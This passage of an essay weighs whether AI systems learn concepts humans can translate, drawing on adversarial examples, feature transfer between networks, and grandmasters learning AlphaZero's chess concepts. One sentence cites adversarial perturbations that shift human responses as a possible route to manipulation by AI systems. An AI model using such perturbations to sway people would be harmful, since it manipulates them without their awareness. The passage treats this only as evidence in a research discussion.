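- A wide variety of learners, including AI systems, will arrive at roughly the same ones.

If all this is true, people should be able to translate most of their concepts into those of a powerful AI system. Wentworth thinks it is probably true, but puts perhaps a 10 to 20% probability on Yudkowsky's view that the concepts that matter will be alien. They disagree less about ordinary objects. Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised to find something like our concept of an electron inside an AI system. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker, such as "easy to understand", because an AI system may have nothing that corresponds to effort.

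Adversarial examples look like evidence against the hypothesis, since networks seem to use features that people don't. One reply from its defenders is that today's image classifiers are at an intermediate stage, too complex to be transparent and not yet good enough to have found the best concepts. Another is that classifiers learn from still pictures, while people learn by moving around among solid objects. Attending to the pattern of a tiger's fur instead of its approaching shape would also have put a person's life at risk.

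The reply about the middle stage is hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on networks not being good enough yet. It does suggest that better networks should become harder to fool without any special training. The comparisons by Hesse and colleagues give mixed support for this prediction, since longer training made networks much harder to fool, but training on captions apparently didn't.

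A better reply is that the hypothesis concerns information that survives noise and distance, which would remove a faint pixel pattern. A digital photograph preserves such patterns, and training rewards a network for using any detail that predicts the label. The network could therefore learn faint patterns in addition to the natural concepts. This fits a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the world contains a limited number of useful concepts and a capable learner will acquire ours among others. Adversarial examples are much stronger evidence that networks learn some non-human concepts than that they fail to learn human ones.

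### What transfer between models adds

Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. This transfer is a sort of convergence, but on features that people mostly don't share. It supports Wentworth's claim that different learners arrive at the same features, but counts against his claim that those features are the ones humans use.

However, the learners in these experiments aren't very different, since they usually have the same training pictures and labels and similar training procedures. Transfer was poor between networks that had learned by different methods. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, it was rare unless correlations in the data pushed every network towards the same arrangement of features. The patterns that networks converge on therefore seem to depend heavily on the data, and we can't infer that any intelligent system would find them.

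Different networks can converge on a pattern that isn't a real property of the object. Yu and colleagues generated coloured blocks without using any images, and several architectures all learned them. A compression trace shared by a whole dataset would also produce transfer between networks. Transfer therefore helps to rule out accidents in one network, but it can't distinguish a hidden property of the object from a local pattern in the data.

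Some adversarial attacks work only because of accidents in one network. A sceptic could test for this by altering a picture so that it fools one network while people and a second network still assign it the original class. Nakkiran did almost exactly this, with perturbations that fooled one network but contained nothing another could learn from. A pattern hardly counts as a concept if it affects only one network and has no effect on a copy trained from a different starting point.

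Some adversarial examples also affect people. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, presents this as a possible route to manipulation by AI systems. Small perturbations shift people's responses by only a few percentage points, compared with dozens for a network. But the shift is in the direction that the networks predict, so people also respond to at least some of the features that networks share.

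### Learning chess from AlphaZero

Chess allows a more direct test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. If it uses concepts that people lack, those concepts can't be artifacts of human labels or of a camera.

In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for alien concepts in the chess program AlphaZero, treating each concept as a direction in the program's internal activity. They kept the concepts that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than games between people and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated a concept, studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first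 ones.

The concepts were unfamiliar to four of the world's best players, who seem to have partly learned them from examples without a verbal explanation. This is evidence against inferring that a concept is untranslatable because it is unfamiliar. But the sample was small, and some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles. The researchers had also selected concepts that another learner could acquire, so the result isn't evidence about the directions they discarded.

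A grandmaster who misses AlphaZero's idea can also still see every piece on the board, while someone looking at a perturbed photograph may not be able to see the pattern at all. Buckner mentions specialised training and augmented-reality headsets as ways people might come to grasp such features. The corresponding experiment would amplify the faint deer pattern until it was visible, train people on labelled examples, and test whether they could then recognise the pattern in new pictures. If they could, the pattern would be hidden but translatable. If they still failed after long practice, adversarial examples would start to support the strongest of the four claims.
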